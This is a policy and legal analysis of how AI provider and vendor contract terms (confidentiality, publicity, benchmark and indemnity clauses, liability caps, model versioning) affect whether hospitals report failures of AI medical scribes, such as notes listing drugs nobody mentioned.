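# How contracts between AI model providers and deployers affect the reporting of AI failures

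## Who supplies AI, who uses it, and where a failure can be reported

Most organisations that use artificial intelligence get it from another company under a contract. The contract sets a price and a level of service, and it can also determine who may talk about the product's faults and who pays for any damage they cause. Hospitals, banks and public agencies now use AI under such contracts, and they are often well placed to see it fail. If contract terms keep them quiet, records of AI failures will be less reliable.

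Several organisations usually stand between a model and the people it affects. A *provider* builds an AI model and supplies access to it. An *application vendor* builds a product on that model and sells it. A *deployer* uses the product in its own work. The *affected person*, such as a patient or a loan applicant, may not know that the provider and the vendor exist. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (Cen, Gailmard and colleagues, 2026) traced such relationships through more than 13,000 public documents, mostly news stories, press releases and company blogs, and found about 9,700 organisations. The relationships look more like a network than a line, because a company can be a supplier in one and a customer in another. The map can show that a vendor relies on a given provider, but it shows much less about the terms, because public documents leave out private deals.

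In health care, for example, OpenAI (2026) names Abridge and Ambience among the companies that use its models for ambient listening and automated clinical documentation. These tools, known as AI scribes, listen to a consultation and draft the clinical note, which the clinician then checks and signs. The vendor accepts the model provider's terms and, in the United States, can apply for a further agreement about patient data. The hospital signs a separate contract with the vendor. The patient may see only a consent form. Burke and Schellmann (2024), in *OpenAI's transcription tool hallucinates more than any other, experts say*, report that a California lawmaker refused to sign one in 2024 because it let a health network share audio of her child's appointment with outside companies.

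The hospital is not a party to the agreement between vendor and provider and may never have read it. If the vendor has promised the provider to keep a fault in the model secret, the hospital could lack information about the fault without knowing why. Some supply chains are shorter. OpenAI also sells a version of ChatGPT directly to hospitals. Epic, which makes health record software, launched a scribe inside that software in February 2026, according to HLTH's *Epic Releases Native AI Charting for Integrated Clinical Documentation* (2026). A hospital that uses Epic's scribe gets its note-writing tool and its record system from the same company.

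### A hospital finds drugs that nobody mentioned

Suppose a hospital licenses an AI scribe from a vendor that built it on a provider's model. Months later, a pharmacist notices that several of the scribe's notes list drugs that neither the doctor nor the patient mentioned.

The hospital is imaginary, but the problem is fairly common. *One note in three* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) compared three commercial scribes on the same 142 consultations. One note replaced ibuprofen, which the patient took for menstrual cramps, with nifedipine, a blood-pressure drug that nobody had mentioned. *AI scribes are getting drug names and diagnoses wrong in NHS records* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes a case collected by Healthwatch, the patient watchdog in England, in which a scribe recorded that a doctor had advised continuing Prozac, which the doctor had neither prescribed nor discussed. The Auditor General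 of Ontario's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government* (2026) reports that, in procurement tests, 12 of the 20 scribes that the province approved recorded a different drug from the one the doctor prescribed, and 9 made up content.

It is less clear how often this happens. Fox and colleagues found at least one verified failure in 31.3% of 565 notes, but the figure depends heavily on the reviewer's instructions. On a sample of the notes, it ranged from 28% under the strictest standard to 97% under the loosest. The consultations were also recordings and scripts, not live care. A tool with a high error count may still be no worse than what it replaced. *Performance, acceptability, and impact of ambient listening scribe technology* (Memon, Brand and colleagues, 2026) reports an Australian hospital trial that compared 18 pairs of notes. The scribe's notes scored higher overall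 than the clinicians' (37.1 against 34.6 out of 40) but slightly lower on accuracy. In the same trial, 47% of the 43 staff who answered a survey had seen the scribe invent things, including medications. So a hospital can have good reasons to keep its scribe and still have failures to report.

It may have a failure, a defect or an incident to report. A *failure* is an output that is wrong or harmful in its intended use, whatever the cause, such as a note that lists nifedipine for a patient who never took it. A *defect* is a lasting property that causes failures and can affect every deployer, such as a tendency of the tool to fill gaps in the audio with invented details. An *incident* is an event in which a failure caused harm or nearly did. For example, a nurse gives the patient nifedipine, or the pharmacist stops the order just in time. Near misses count because they provide much the same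 information as injuries, and Joyce, Economou and Silcox (2026) point out in *AI Safety in Health Systems* that they often happen more frequently. Laws use narrower classes of incident.

The hospital sees failures one at a time and has to infer the defect. In the three-scribe audit, one group of 53 findings involved notes that left out a diagnosis the doctor had stated aloud. All 53 came from one product and occurred in both of its note templates, so the cause is probably that product's format. Invented patient names and wrong medication lists turned up in all three products, which could be due to a weakness in a shared model, similar weaknesses in separate models, or poor audio. A hospital that runs a single scribe is unlikely to be able to tell these causes apart, yet the cause determines whether the vendor or the provider has to fix the problem. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026)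 makes the general point that users know best how they will use a system but may know nothing of failure modes that others have found further up the chain.

### Who can receive the report, and what they can do with it

The supplier is the natural first place to report a failure, because it can change the product. It may also be able to reproduce the error, compare it with other customers' complaints and pass it on to the model provider. Joyce and colleagues advise hospitals to set up a defined route for these reports.

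A report that stops with the vendor can leave other hospitals uninformed. The vendor might adjust the settings only for the customer that complained. Or it might repair the tool for everybody without telling them, and the false drugs already in other hospitals' records would stay there because nobody would know to look for them. If the weakness is in the provider's model, hospitals using a rival scribe built on the same model won't hear about it unless the vendor tells the provider, the provider tells the rival vendor, and the rival vendor tells its customers. *AI Supply Chains* (2025) identifies poor communication between organisations as one way a flaw in a single model update can spread to many downstream products.

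A *regulator* can collect reports from many hospitals, spot a pattern that no single hospital could see and, if it has the power, order a correction. An *adverse event report* is a report to a regulator that a medical product may have caused or contributed to harm. Scribes fit this system badly. Joyce and colleagues note that many documentation tools fall outside the authority of the US Food and Drug Administration, and some outside any federal regulation. Stanciuc reported that in England, where 27 scribes are in use, the medicines regulator had not classified them as medical devices by the end of August 2026. So a hospital may have a serious finding that no regulator has a clear duty to act on.

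*Other deployers* can act at once by searching their own notes for the same error, warning their clinicians or switching the tool off. Channels for alerting them exist but are new. In August 2026 the patient-safety organisation ECRI began to accept reports of AI errors in its reporting network (Taylor, 2026, *ECRI expands reporting network to AI errors*). Vendors also run user groups for their customers, though these are an awkward place to criticise the vendor. The American College of Radiology pools results from certain AI tools in a registry and sends each participating organisation its own analysis.

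The *public* includes patients, journalists, researchers and future buyers. Patients can check their own records, and Healthwatch found that they are often the ones who notice a scribe's mistakes. Joyce and colleagues expect patients to catch few errors by clinical AI in general, because most clinical AI is invisible to them. Scribes are probably an exception, since the patient may receive a letter that the scribe drafted. How much the public can do also depends on how detailed the published reports are. Fox and colleagues identify their products only as Scribes A, B and C, so a hospital that reads about the nifedipine note can't tell whether it uses the scribe that wrote it.

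### The contract terms at issue

Several kinds of term could affect which of these audiences the hospital tells:

- A *confidentiality clause* forbids sharing information that the contract defines as secret.
- A *non-disparagement clause* forbids negative statements, true or false, about the other party.
- A *benchmark clause* forbids or limits publishing test results about a product.
- *Gag clause* is the informal name for any term whose effect is to stop a customer discussing a product's faults, whatever its heading in the contract.
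- An *indemnity* is a promise by one party to bear the cost of certain claims against the other.
- Under a *hold-harmless clause* the customer agrees not to hold the supplier liable, even for the supplier's own faults.
- A *liability cap* is a ceiling on what one party can recover from the other.
- A *carve-out* is an exception that takes certain statements or claims out of a clause's reach, such as reports to a regulator.
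- A *safe harbour* is a promise, in a law or a contract, that nobody will punish a good-faith report or use it against the person or organisation that made it.

### Would a different contract have changed anything?

Suppose the hospital tells only the vendor about the false drugs, and its contract contains a confidentiality clause. The clause explains why the hospital told nobody else only if the hospital would have done so under a different contract, and nobody can observe the same hospital under both contracts.

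The three-scribe audit is a small example of a contract limiting what gets reported. Under the products' terms, the auditors could not reproduce notes at length, so they printed short fragments and paraphrased the rest. Readers saw less of the evidence, but the audit was still published. A hospital has more at stake than outside auditors do, and at least five things other than a gag clause could explain its silence.

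The hospital may never have noticed the error, because a false drug in a fluent note looks like any other line. One doctor in the Australian trial told Memon and colleagues, "I know that busy doctors don't check things". If nobody at the hospital spotted the error, changing what the contract allowed people to say would not have produced a report.

Staff may also have noticed the wrong drug but blamed a colleague's typing or an out-of-date medication list instead of the AI. Joyce and colleagues list misattribution among the reasons AI-related events go unreported, along with staff not knowing that a tool contains AI. The product's design can make this worse. Burke and Schellmann described a scribe from Nabla, built on OpenAI's speech recognition model Whisper, which 40 health systems had started to use by 2024. Whisper was known to invent text, including a non-existent medication in one transcript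 that researchers examined, and Nabla's tool erased the original audio for what the company called data safety reasons. Without a recording, a hospital can't easily show that the doctor never mentioned the drug. *Ambient AI Scribe Implementation in an Ambulatory Setting* adds that outsiders struggle to validate a scribe's safety because its algorithms are proprietary.

Fear of lawsuits is a third possibility. Patients who want to sue the hospital could use a public statement that its records contain false drug entries. To address this concern, Joyce and colleagues suggest that policymakers consider safe harbours for hospitals that share safety information.

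The hospital may also depend on the supplier. Cen and colleagues argue that dependence gives suppliers power, even without a contract clause. A hospital that gets its scribe and health records from one company may not want a public dispute with that company. The vendor can depend on its model provider in the same way. *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (2025) explains that products built around one model's quirks are costly to move to another.

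Finally, the hospital may have had nowhere to report an AI error. It could not have used ECRI's expanded network before August 2026, and it may still have no regulator to report to.

Suppose that out of 100 failures, staff notice 20 and trace 10 of those to the scribe, and that fear of lawsuits and dependence on the vendor would prevent 6 of the 10 from being reported even without a gag clause. Removing the clause could then add at most 4 reports, so blaming it for all 100 unreported failures would overstate its effect at least 25 times over. It is also possible to understate the contract's effect, because its terms can contribute to the other causes of silence. An indemnity may change how much the hospital fears a lawsuit. A benchmark clause may discourage tests that would have exposed a failure, so the contract may be partly responsible even when the hospital never noticed the problem.

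No single kind of evidence can separate all these factors. Contract texts show what a deployer may say, but people ignore some clauses and obey others that no court would enforce. Economic theory can predict the direction of an incentive's effect, but rarely its size. The closest precedent is health record software, whose contracts restricted discussion of defects until the United States banned those restrictions, but other things changed over the same years and the software was not AI. Researchers can use surveys and interviews to ask people why they kept quiet, although the organisations with the strictest contracts may be the least willing to answer. Medical device reports and the newer AI incident laws can help show what happens when reporting is a legal duty, but regulators can't tell what share of failures is reported because they can count only the reports they receive.

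## What AI contracts let a deployer say

Under OpenAI's and Anthropic's standard terms, a hospital that buys AI directly from either company can tell others about most of the failures it finds itself. It usually can't share what the supplier has told it in confidence, and OpenAI's terms make it risky to name the product in public. Neither company's main contract bans criticism as such. If a hospital buys an AI scribe from an application vendor, what it can say depends on the vendor's contract, which is often private.

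Providers can revise their standard terms at about a month's notice, so the date of each version matters. ConductAtlas (2026), a service that tracks companies' terms, captured the latest version of Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* on 21 October 2026. OpenAI issued its services agreement, the contract for business customers, in May 2025 and replaced it with a version dated 1 January 2026. ConductAtlas had recorded no further change by late October. The passages it quotes from the 2026 version match the 2025 wording, but none concerns confidentiality. OpenAI kept the confidentiality and publicity clauses, with some changes, in a version for federal agencies that the US General Services Administration approved on 30 April 2026, which is better evidence that those clauses have lasted. Google and Microsoft also sell AI models to businesses, and their contracts may be stricter or looser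 on these points.

### What counts as confidential

Both contracts protect information that one party shares with the other if the sharer labels it confidential or the recipient should reasonably understand that it is confidential.

| | OpenAI (May 2025 version) | Anthropic (current online terms) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Prompts and outputs | Confidential; the customer owns the outputs | The customer's own confidential information; the customer owns the outputs |
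| The customer's own test results | No specific clause | No specific clause |
| Who may receive the other party's secrets | Affiliates, employees, contractors and agents who need them and accept similar duties | Employees, agents and advisors who need them and accept similar duties |
| How long the duty lasts | No stated period; not on the list of clauses that outlast the contract | Outlasts the contract, with no end date |
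| Public statements by the customer | Needs permission to use OpenAI's name or logo in media, or to discuss the relationship | No restriction |
| Benchmark clause | None | None |
| Non-disparagement clause | None | None |

A wrong note is an output, so the confidentiality clause covers it, but the clause protects the customer. Anthropic's contract makes this explicit. OpenAI's definition includes outputs without specifying whose confidential information they are, but the natural reading is the same because the customer owns them. On this reading, both contracts let the hospital release the note, though patient privacy law still limits what it can show.

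The contracts restrict the hospital's own test results even less. If a pharmacist checks 200 notes and counts the invented drugs, the count doesn't meet either definition because the supplier never disclosed it. Both contracts also exclude information that a party develops independently. Both make the customer responsible for judging whether outputs are good enough for its purposes, which would be difficult without testing them. Anthropic also requires customers to warn their users that outputs may be false, but a customer can do this without mentioning any particular defect.

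Contracts restrict some kinds of testing more tightly. OpenAI's *Data processing addendum* lets customers audit how the company handles personal data only under a confidentiality agreement. An older wording, reproduced in Law Insider's *Common use of Processing Requirements Clause in Contracts*, made the results of such audits OpenAI's confidential information. These terms concern data protection, so they wouldn't cover a count of the wrong drugs in a model's output. However, OpenAI forbids customers to bypass its safety measures, and both companies forbid reverse engineering, so a hospital that deliberately tried to break a model's safeguards could breach the contract before it published anything.

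The consequences of a breach could make a hospital's lawyers cautious in doubtful cases. Under OpenAI's agreement, each party agrees that a breach of confidentiality would cause "substantial harm" that money alone could not repair. This makes it easier for OpenAI to ask a court for an order stopping the disclosure. The contract also shields both parties from claims for indirect losses, such as lost profits, but a party that breaches confidentiality loses this protection.

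### Naming the supplier in public

The broadest restriction in OpenAI's agreement is in a clause headed "No Publicity". Without written permission, neither party may put the other's name or logo on its websites or in media or marketing materials. Neither may make "any public statement about its relationship with the other Party" or about the agreement.

Although the clause was probably written with advertising in mind, nothing limits it to advertising, and it applies to praise as much as to complaints. Suppose the hospital posts a safety bulletin on its website warning that ChatGPT for Healthcare, which OpenAI sells to hospitals, has added drugs to its notes. The hospital could argue that it is describing a product and not a relationship. But the bulletin still reveals that the hospital is a customer, and it puts a product name closely tied to OpenAI on a website. A cautious lawyer might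 tell the hospital to ask permission first or to leave the name out, which would make the warning much less useful to other hospitals.

An early version of Anthropic's terms had a similar rule, which required the company and its customers to get each other's permission before making public statements about the customer's use of Anthropic's services. The rule was gone by 1 May 2024, when Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* (2024) let the company name its customers and asked them to consider requests for quotes and joint marketing. The current terms keep this arrangement and let customers opt out of being named. They place no matching limit on what customers may say about Anthropic, so a large provider can evidently do business without one.

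Neither OpenAI's services agreement nor Anthropic's commercial terms contains a non-disparagement clause binding customers. Nor do the universal service terms that Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing business, applies to everything it sells, including AI. AWS does prohibit recruiters who advertise on its student jobs site from posting content that is "disparaging to AWS" or its services, so the lack of a similar ban in the universal terms is unlikely to be an oversight.

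OpenAI's 2024 dispute over non-disparagement concerned departing employees. The company's *General Release* from that year is an agreement with a former employee and places no duty on customers. The dispute is therefore not evidence that hospitals or other deployers have signed anything similar.

### Benchmark clauses

Programmers often call a benchmark clause a DeWitt clause, after David DeWitt, a database researcher at the University of Wisconsin. By the usual account, DeWitt published tests in the early 1980s in which Oracle's database did badly, and Oracle responded by forbidding customers to publish benchmark results without its approval. Other database companies later adopted similar terms.

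AWS (2026) has a milder version in its service terms of 11 May 2026. Customers may test its services and publish the results on two conditions. They must publish all the information needed to repeat the test and give it to AWS. They must also agree that AWS may test their products and publish the results, whatever their own contracts say, so a company that has published tests of AWS can't enforce its own DeWitt clause against AWS. Hacklines' *Section 1.8 of the AWS service terms includes*, a reposted comment, compares this to copyleft, the rule in some free software licences that people who build on the software must share their work on the same terms.

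The second condition hardly restricts hospitals, because they rarely sell software. The first could be an obstacle, even though it looks like good scientific practice. It applies to any AWS service, including AWS HealthScribe, which drafts clinical notes. To repeat a count of invented drugs in those notes, an outsider would need the recordings of the consultations and a reliable record of what each patient was taking. A hospital generally can't publish those for real patients, so the condition may be hardest to meet when the evidence comes from actual care. The hospital could script mock consultations and release everything, but the error rate might differ from the one in its own clinics. AWS might accept a careful description of the method without the recordings, though the clause requires "all information necessary".

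The condition also applies when a customer lets somebody else do the testing. If a vendor builds a scribe on an AWS service and permits a hospital to publish test results for that service, the vendor must ensure that the publication includes the required information, so it would have a reason to put the same condition in the hospital's contract.

Terms for unfinished products can be much stricter. When a customer tries an AWS service labelled beta or preview, AWS owns any observations about the service's performance that the customer reports back, and the customer may use them only for its own evaluation. Everything about the service is confidential, including its existence. A hospital that found nonexistent drugs in the output of an AWS preview would generally need permission to warn another hospital. xAI, which makes the Grok models, also treats its beta products as confidential. OpenAI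 disclaims liability for beta services but adds no special secrecy rule. Early users may therefore be the least free to report failures, even though their reports could save later users the most trouble.

### Disclosure "required by law"

Confidentiality clauses usually allow a party to make disclosures that the law requires. AWS simply allows disclosure "as required by law". OpenAI asks the customer to make reasonable efforts to warn it beforehand, where the law permits. Anthropic's exception also covers court and administrative orders, but the customer must notify Anthropic promptly and cooperate fully with its efforts "to prevent or narrow the scope of disclosure". Anthropic added the quoted words recently; its 2024 terms required notice and full cooperation but didn't mention preventing or narrowing disclosure.

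The exception protects mandatory reports but may not protect voluntary ones. If a law requires the hospital to tell a regulator about a serious incident, the hospital can include as much of the supplier's confidential information as the law demands. If the regulator only invites such reports, the exception doesn't apply because no law requires the disclosure. Even for mandatory reports, OpenAI's and Anthropic's exceptions cover disclosure only "to the extent" that the law requires it, so a hospital that must describe an incident but chooses to attach the supplier's full internal analysis might go beyond what the contract allows.

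Hospitals often have no legal duty to report scribes' mistakes, so the exception is least useful for products like these, which regulators watch least closely.

A hospital needs the exception only for confidential information. The pharmacist's findings aren't confidential, so the hospital can send them to a regulator even if no law requires it. The gap concerns only what the hospital learned from its supplier, such as fault notices, unpublished error rates or explanations of the cause. A regulator with the power to demand documents could close the gap by ordering the hospital to produce them, but it would first have to suspect that they existed.

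### Four ways to tell someone

Suppose the hospital buys directly from a provider under its standard terms and wants to tell someone else about the false drugs.

The hospital could start by posting a screenshot of an incorrect note with the patient's details removed. The hospital owns the note, and neither OpenAI's nor Anthropic's confidentiality clause prevents it from publishing its own information. Under OpenAI's agreement, it would be safer to crop out OpenAI's name and logo and leave the supplier out of the caption. Anthropic's terms contain no such restriction on naming. One note probably doesn't count as a benchmark under AWS's terms, though AWS's definition also includes "evaluations", which is a vague term.

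OpenAI's and Anthropic's confidentiality clauses also don't stop the hospital from publishing an error rate if it calculated the rate from its own records. OpenAI's publicity clause again makes it risky to name the company alongside the result. AWS lets the hospital publish the rate but requires it to supply everything needed to repeat the test. If the product was an AWS preview, the hospital may not be able to publish the rate at all.

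Forwarding the supplier's confidential fault notice to another hospital is the clearest breach of the four. The supplier labelled the information confidential, and an unrelated hospital isn't a permitted recipient. A hospital in the same group might be, because OpenAI permits disclosure to affiliates that need the information, but Anthropic lists only employees, agents and advisors.

The hospital could still tell its neighbour what it had found before the notice arrived. OpenAI's agreement excludes information that the customer already knew. Anthropic's 2024 terms had the same exclusion, but the current ones don't, so an Anthropic customer would have to rely on the exclusion for information developed independently. That should normally cover a pharmacist's own discovery. Without a dated record showing that the discovery came first, the hospital may find it hard to prove which facts came from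 its own staff and which from the notice.

Finally, the hospital could write to a regulator unprompted. A private letter isn't a public statement, so OpenAI's publicity clause probably doesn't apply, and the hospital is free to include its own findings. Attaching the fault notice is riskier. Both contracts forbid disclosure to third parties outside their lists, with no general exception for regulators, and an unprompted letter isn't "required by law". Courts might refuse to enforce a confidentiality clause in such a case, but neither contract says so.

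In all four cases, the contracts restrict the hospital much less in sharing its own observations than in sharing the supplier's knowledge. But the supplier's knowledge may be more valuable, because the hospital knows that some of its notes contain false drug entries, while the supplier may know how many customers have the same problem, which version introduced it and whether a repair works.

### What changes when a vendor or a negotiator is involved

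Most of these rights belong to the provider's customer. When a hospital buys an AI scribe from a vendor, that customer is the vendor, and as between the two companies, the vendor owns the outputs. The hospital's rights in the notes, and its freedom to publish them, come from its contract with the vendor. The limits on quotation in the three-scribe audit show that such contracts can be stricter than the providers' terms.

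The provider's terms can also keep a vendor from passing information to hospitals. Suppose a provider tells a vendor in confidence that a model update has made invented drug names more common. Both OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms let the vendor share this with its own staff and certain others who work for it or advise it, but not with the hospitals that buy its scribe. The vendor could test its own product and warn hospitals about any errors it found, but it would need the provider's permission to pass on the original message.

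The contracts also don't require anyone to send such a message. OpenAI must notify customers when an update materially reduces a service's functionality, and its data terms require notice of breaches involving personal data. A model's tendency to make up drugs wouldn't obviously trigger either duty. OpenAI also doesn't promise that defects "will be corrected".

Signed contracts may differ from the published ones, so researchers who read only the standard terms will miss any negotiated changes. If the documents in an OpenAI contract conflict, the order form takes priority. A large customer could therefore in principle negotiate an order form that gives it a right to publish faults, overriding the standard publicity clause. It could also accept a stricter clause than the public one. A separate policy on sharing and publication is also part of the agreement, but has the lowest priority.

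The versions for US federal agencies give some idea of what a strong buyer can get, though they are standard texts for a class of customers, not the private deal of a single hospital. For these customers, OpenAI dropped the passage in which the customer concedes that a breach would cause substantial harm. It also gave up the right to suspend the service merely because the customer has violated the agreement. The federal version of Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* removes the company's usual right to end the contract without giving a reason.

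Both federal versions also recognise the Freedom of Information Act, the law that lets people request records from US federal agencies. The law may oblige an agency to release information even if the supplier has marked it confidential, but the agency must first give the supplier notice or a chance to object. A journalist could therefore sometimes obtain from a federal hospital a fault notice that a private hospital would have to keep secret. The journalist would need to know what to ask for, and the supplier could argue that an exemption applies.

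The federal buyers gained more freedom to speak on only some points. OpenAI's "No Publicity" clause is unchanged, and its confidentiality clause now explicitly outlasts the contract, a provision absent from the May 2025 version for ordinary customers. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic added a right to tell other agencies about faults or to report them voluntarily to a regulator. The companies may have refused such rights, but it seems just as likely that nobody asked for them.

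### Logs and model versions

A hospital that is free to report a failure still needs evidence of it. At a minimum, it needs the note containing the error, some record of the consultation, the date, and the version of the model that wrote the note.

Direct customers may be able to get some of this themselves. According to OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), the administrators of an organisation's ChatGPT account may be able to view, share and delete content and to see logs of its use. When a hospital uses a vendor's scribe, the provider's logs belong to the vendor's account, so the hospital gets only what the vendor stores and agrees to hand over. Some vendors keep very little. Nabla, for example, deletes the original audio.

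Evidence can also disappear when the contract ends. OpenAI deletes a former customer's content within 30 days, unless the law requires it to keep the content or the customer agrees otherwise. Under its customer agreement of 1 June 2026, AWS (2026) generally gives former customers who have paid their bills 30 days to retrieve their content. A hospital that drops a product because of its errors should therefore copy the records before the contract ends.

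The model version is harder to establish. Facchini's *Auditing a Moving Target* (2026) examined the public documents of OpenAI, Google, Mistral, Anthropic, DeepSeek and Together AI, which hosts other developers' models. None of the contracts guaranteed that a specific model would stay the same or that the company would announce changes to it, and all of them reserved a right to change or discontinue the service. Some companies promise notice before they retire a model, but only in documentation they can edit at any time. The promised periods ranged from none to six months. In the two cases where Facchini could compare promise with practice, OpenAI and Mistral each gave three months' notice despite a six-month policy. One person coded the documents with help from a language model and no second reader checked the findings, although Facchini published the full list of passages.

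A provider can also serve a different model under an existing name. On 8 October 2026, Google began redirecting requests for one version of its Gemini model to the next version. Google announced the change in its changelog, but a customer who looked only at the model's responses would not have known.

Even a model that keeps its name may behave differently over time. Facchini asked language models to act as investors and found that they offered more money to founders from elite universities. A year later, Facchini repeated the test on one OpenAI model that had kept the same name. The gap was about four-fifths of its original size, and the wider pattern of bias had changed significantly. OpenAI says it adjusts its infrastructure a few times a year in ways that can affect outputs, but its documents don't show whether such an adjustment caused this change. The repeated test shows that a result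 can go out of date without any visible sign, but it didn't involve medicine, so a hospital can't use it to estimate how much a scribe's error rate might change.

By the time the hospital with the false drugs in its notes has reviewed enough of them to publish an error rate, the model may have changed. The supplier can reply, perhaps correctly, that the figure describes an old version. The hospital can't rerun the old version to check, and it may not be able to show which version wrote which note. Other hospitals that read the report can't tell whether their own product still has the defect.

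A few terms offer some stability. AWS promises 12 months' notice before it discontinues a material function a customer is using, with exceptions for emergencies, legal claims and compliance with the law. That promise probably wouldn't cover an update that left the function in place but made its notes less accurate. Anthropic assures federal agencies that it has developed its services to operate in line with their model cards (the documents that describe each model) and that overall security will not materially decrease. Neither promise gives a customer the right to keep using a particular version.

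### Whether anyone obeys or enforces these terms

Contract texts don't show how people behave. Staff may post a screenshot without knowing that the contract has a publicity clause. A supplier may see the post and decide that a legal threat would only attract more attention. But a hospital's lawyers may also read the clause more broadly than the supplier intended and stop a warning that nobody would have challenged. In one documented case, the scribe auditors followed such a term and shortened their quotations.

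Enforcement would also be hard to see from outside. Under both OpenAI's and Anthropic's standard terms, the parties first try to settle disputes informally, and most that remain go to arbitration, which is usually private. A warning letter that persuaded a hospital to delete a post would leave no court record. A lack of reported lawsuits is therefore weak evidence that suppliers never use these clauses.

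Providers can also put pressure on a critic by ending the contract or declining to renew it. Anthropic and AWS can each end a standard contract on 30 days' notice without giving a reason. OpenAI has no equivalent right in its May 2025 agreement, but it can decline to renew. The contracts don't show whether a provider has ever dropped a customer for talking about a fault, or whether customers keep quiet for fear of being dropped.

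## Indemnities and the incentive to report or stay silent

Even a hospital that is free to publish a failure may keep quiet if publishing would cost it money, and the largest cost is probably a lawsuit. If a nurse gives a patient nifedipine because of a false entry in a note, and the patient sues, the hospital or its insurer normally pays the lawyers and any damages under the large AI providers' standard terms. The providers promise to cover copyright and other intellectual property claims, but not claims that a wrong output injured someone. At least one scribe vendor also makes its customers cover the vendor's losses from such injuries.

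### What suppliers cover

Anthropic will defend customers against claims that their paid use of its service, or the resulting output, violates intellectual property rights, and will pay the judgment or any settlement it approves. This includes claims about the data Anthropic used to train its models. OpenAI and AWS make similar promises about outputs, and AWS's covered products include HealthScribe. Google Cloud offers one indemnity for intellectual property claims about its training data and another for those about generated output.

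These promises would help if a scribe copied a page of a medical textbook into a note and the publisher sued, but not if the scribe wrongly added nifedipine and the patient's blood pressure fell dangerously low. Providers may prefer this split because they choose the training data, while harm from a false drug entry also depends on whether a clinician checks the note. But only the provider can retrain the model, so the contracts leave customers with much of the cost of defects they can't repair.

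Some customers negotiate broader protection. According to ArentFox Schiff's *AI Service Agreements in Health Care*, a law firm's guide, certain vendors now cover other claims about outputs, such as defamation, privacy violations and breaches of regulations. One of its sample clauses keeps the vendor liable for outputs that miss agreed accuracy targets. A hospital with that clause would have a reason to measure the scribe's error rate, because it would need the measurement to make a claim. Epstein Becker Green's *Essential Checklist*, also from a law firm, warns that most AI vendors disclaim any warranty of accuracy. Neither firm counts how many hospitals get the better terms, and both advise buyers, so their sample clauses are better evidence of what buyers request than of what vendors agree to.

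### What hospitals cover in return

| Supplier | Claims the supplier covers | Claims the customer covers | Cap on most other liability |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI (May 2025 version) | Intellectual property | Customer's content or applications; use in breach of contract | 12 months' payments |
| Anthropic | Intellectual property | Customer's inputs and data; use in breach of certain rules | 12 months' fees |
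| AWS | Intellectual property | Any use of the services by the customer or its users | 12 months' payments for the services at fault |
| PointClickCare | None in its scribe addendum | Death or injury linked to the scribe | No figure in the addendum |
| Veradigm | None in its scribe agreement | None in its scribe agreement | Fees paid for the scribe |

A patient can sue the provider as well as the hospital, and the customer's indemnity then determines who pays for the provider's defence. OpenAI requires customers to cover claims related to their content, and its contract deals with outputs under that heading. The hospital could therefore have to cover a suit against OpenAI over a false note. Anthropic limits this part of its indemnity to inputs and other data that the customer supplied. The recording of a consultation is an input, but a claim about a drug that nobody mentioned in the recording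 fits that wording poorly.

AWS has the broadest wording of the three. The customer must cover third-party claims about its use of the services and pay AWS's hourly rates for the time its employees spend answering related subpoenas. AWS's terms for AI services also make customers responsible for liability from clinical use.

When a hospital buys from an application vendor, the vendor owes these indemnities to the provider. OpenAI's version explicitly covers claims about customers' applications, which would include a scribe, so the vendor has a reason to demand a matching indemnity from the hospital.

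PointClickCare's *Addendum to MSA* (2026) contains such a promise. PointClickCare sells record software to nursing homes and other care providers, and its scribe runs on Nabla's technology. Customers must indemnify the company for losses from a third party's death or injury caused by the scribe's output or by the customer's failure to find and correct an error in it. The clause has no exception for defects that PointClickCare or Nabla introduced. It also releases PointClickCare from these losses, much like the hold-harmless clauses in older health record contracts. A court might refuse to enforce part of the clause, but a nursing home deciding whether to publish a warning can't count on that.

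This indemnity could make a public warning more expensive for the nursing home, which may have to pay for both companies' defences if the warning leads an injured resident's family to sue them. The warning would also reveal that the nursing home's own staff had missed the error. All the suppliers in the table make customers responsible for checking outputs, so a hospital that reports a drug falsely listed in a signed note is also reporting its own failure to catch the error. A near miss is easier to report, because the hospital can show that somebody caught the mistake.

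Along with these financial terms, the two scribe contracts limit what customers can say much more strictly than OpenAI's and Anthropic's standard contracts do. PointClickCare forbids customers from disclosing any benchmarking or performance test results to third parties. Veradigm (2025) treats test results, and even customers' opinions of its scribe, as its own confidential information. A clinic using Veradigm's scribe is therefore responsible for finding the scribe's errors but needs permission to tell another clinic how many it found.

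### Liability caps

A cap on the supplier's liability to the hospital doesn't limit what a patient can recover from either of them.

OpenAI, Anthropic and AWS cap their liability at what the customer paid over the previous 12 months. ConductAtlas found the same cap in OpenAI's 2026 terms. OpenAI lifts the cap for gross negligence and wilful misconduct. If a hospital pays a supplier $300,000 a year and loses a $2 million patient claim, it could normally recover at most $300,000 from the supplier. It would first have to show that the supplier broke the contract, which is difficult when the supplier never promised accurate outputs. The supplier could also argue that the patient's claim is an indirect loss, which the contracts generally exclude.

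Veradigm charges $1 for each consultation and caps its liability at the fees paid. A clinic that recorded 20,000 consultations could recover at most $20,000, no matter how many patients the errors harmed.

All three providers exempt indemnities from the cap. This helps the customer with copyright claims, but it can help only the provider when a patient is injured, because the provider has given no indemnity for patient injuries. AWS could demand an unlimited amount from a hospital over a patient's lawsuit, while the hospital's own claim against AWS would be capped.

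Caps could indirectly reduce public information about failures. A hospital that can recover only $20,000 has little reason to pay experts to trace an error to the scribe, and no reason to fight a long dispute that might make the error public. But a supplier with a low cap has less to lose by discussing a fault honestly. Higher caps could improve investigations but also make suppliers more defensive.

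### Conditions that affect disclosure

Indemnities usually require the protected party to give prompt notice of a claim, cooperate, and let the party that pays control the defence. These conditions could discourage a hospital from speaking about a failure, though in the providers' standard terms they apply to a narrow set of cases.

The indemnity clauses require notice only once there is a legal claim, so a hospital that finds false drug entries in its notes doesn't have to notify anyone under them until it receives one. All three providers' terms then require the party seeking cover to give prompt notice. Anthropic can refuse to pay over late notice only if the delay materially harmed the defence. AWS's promise applies "only if" the customer gave prompt notice, so a customer that gives late notice is in a weaker position than under Anthropic's terms.

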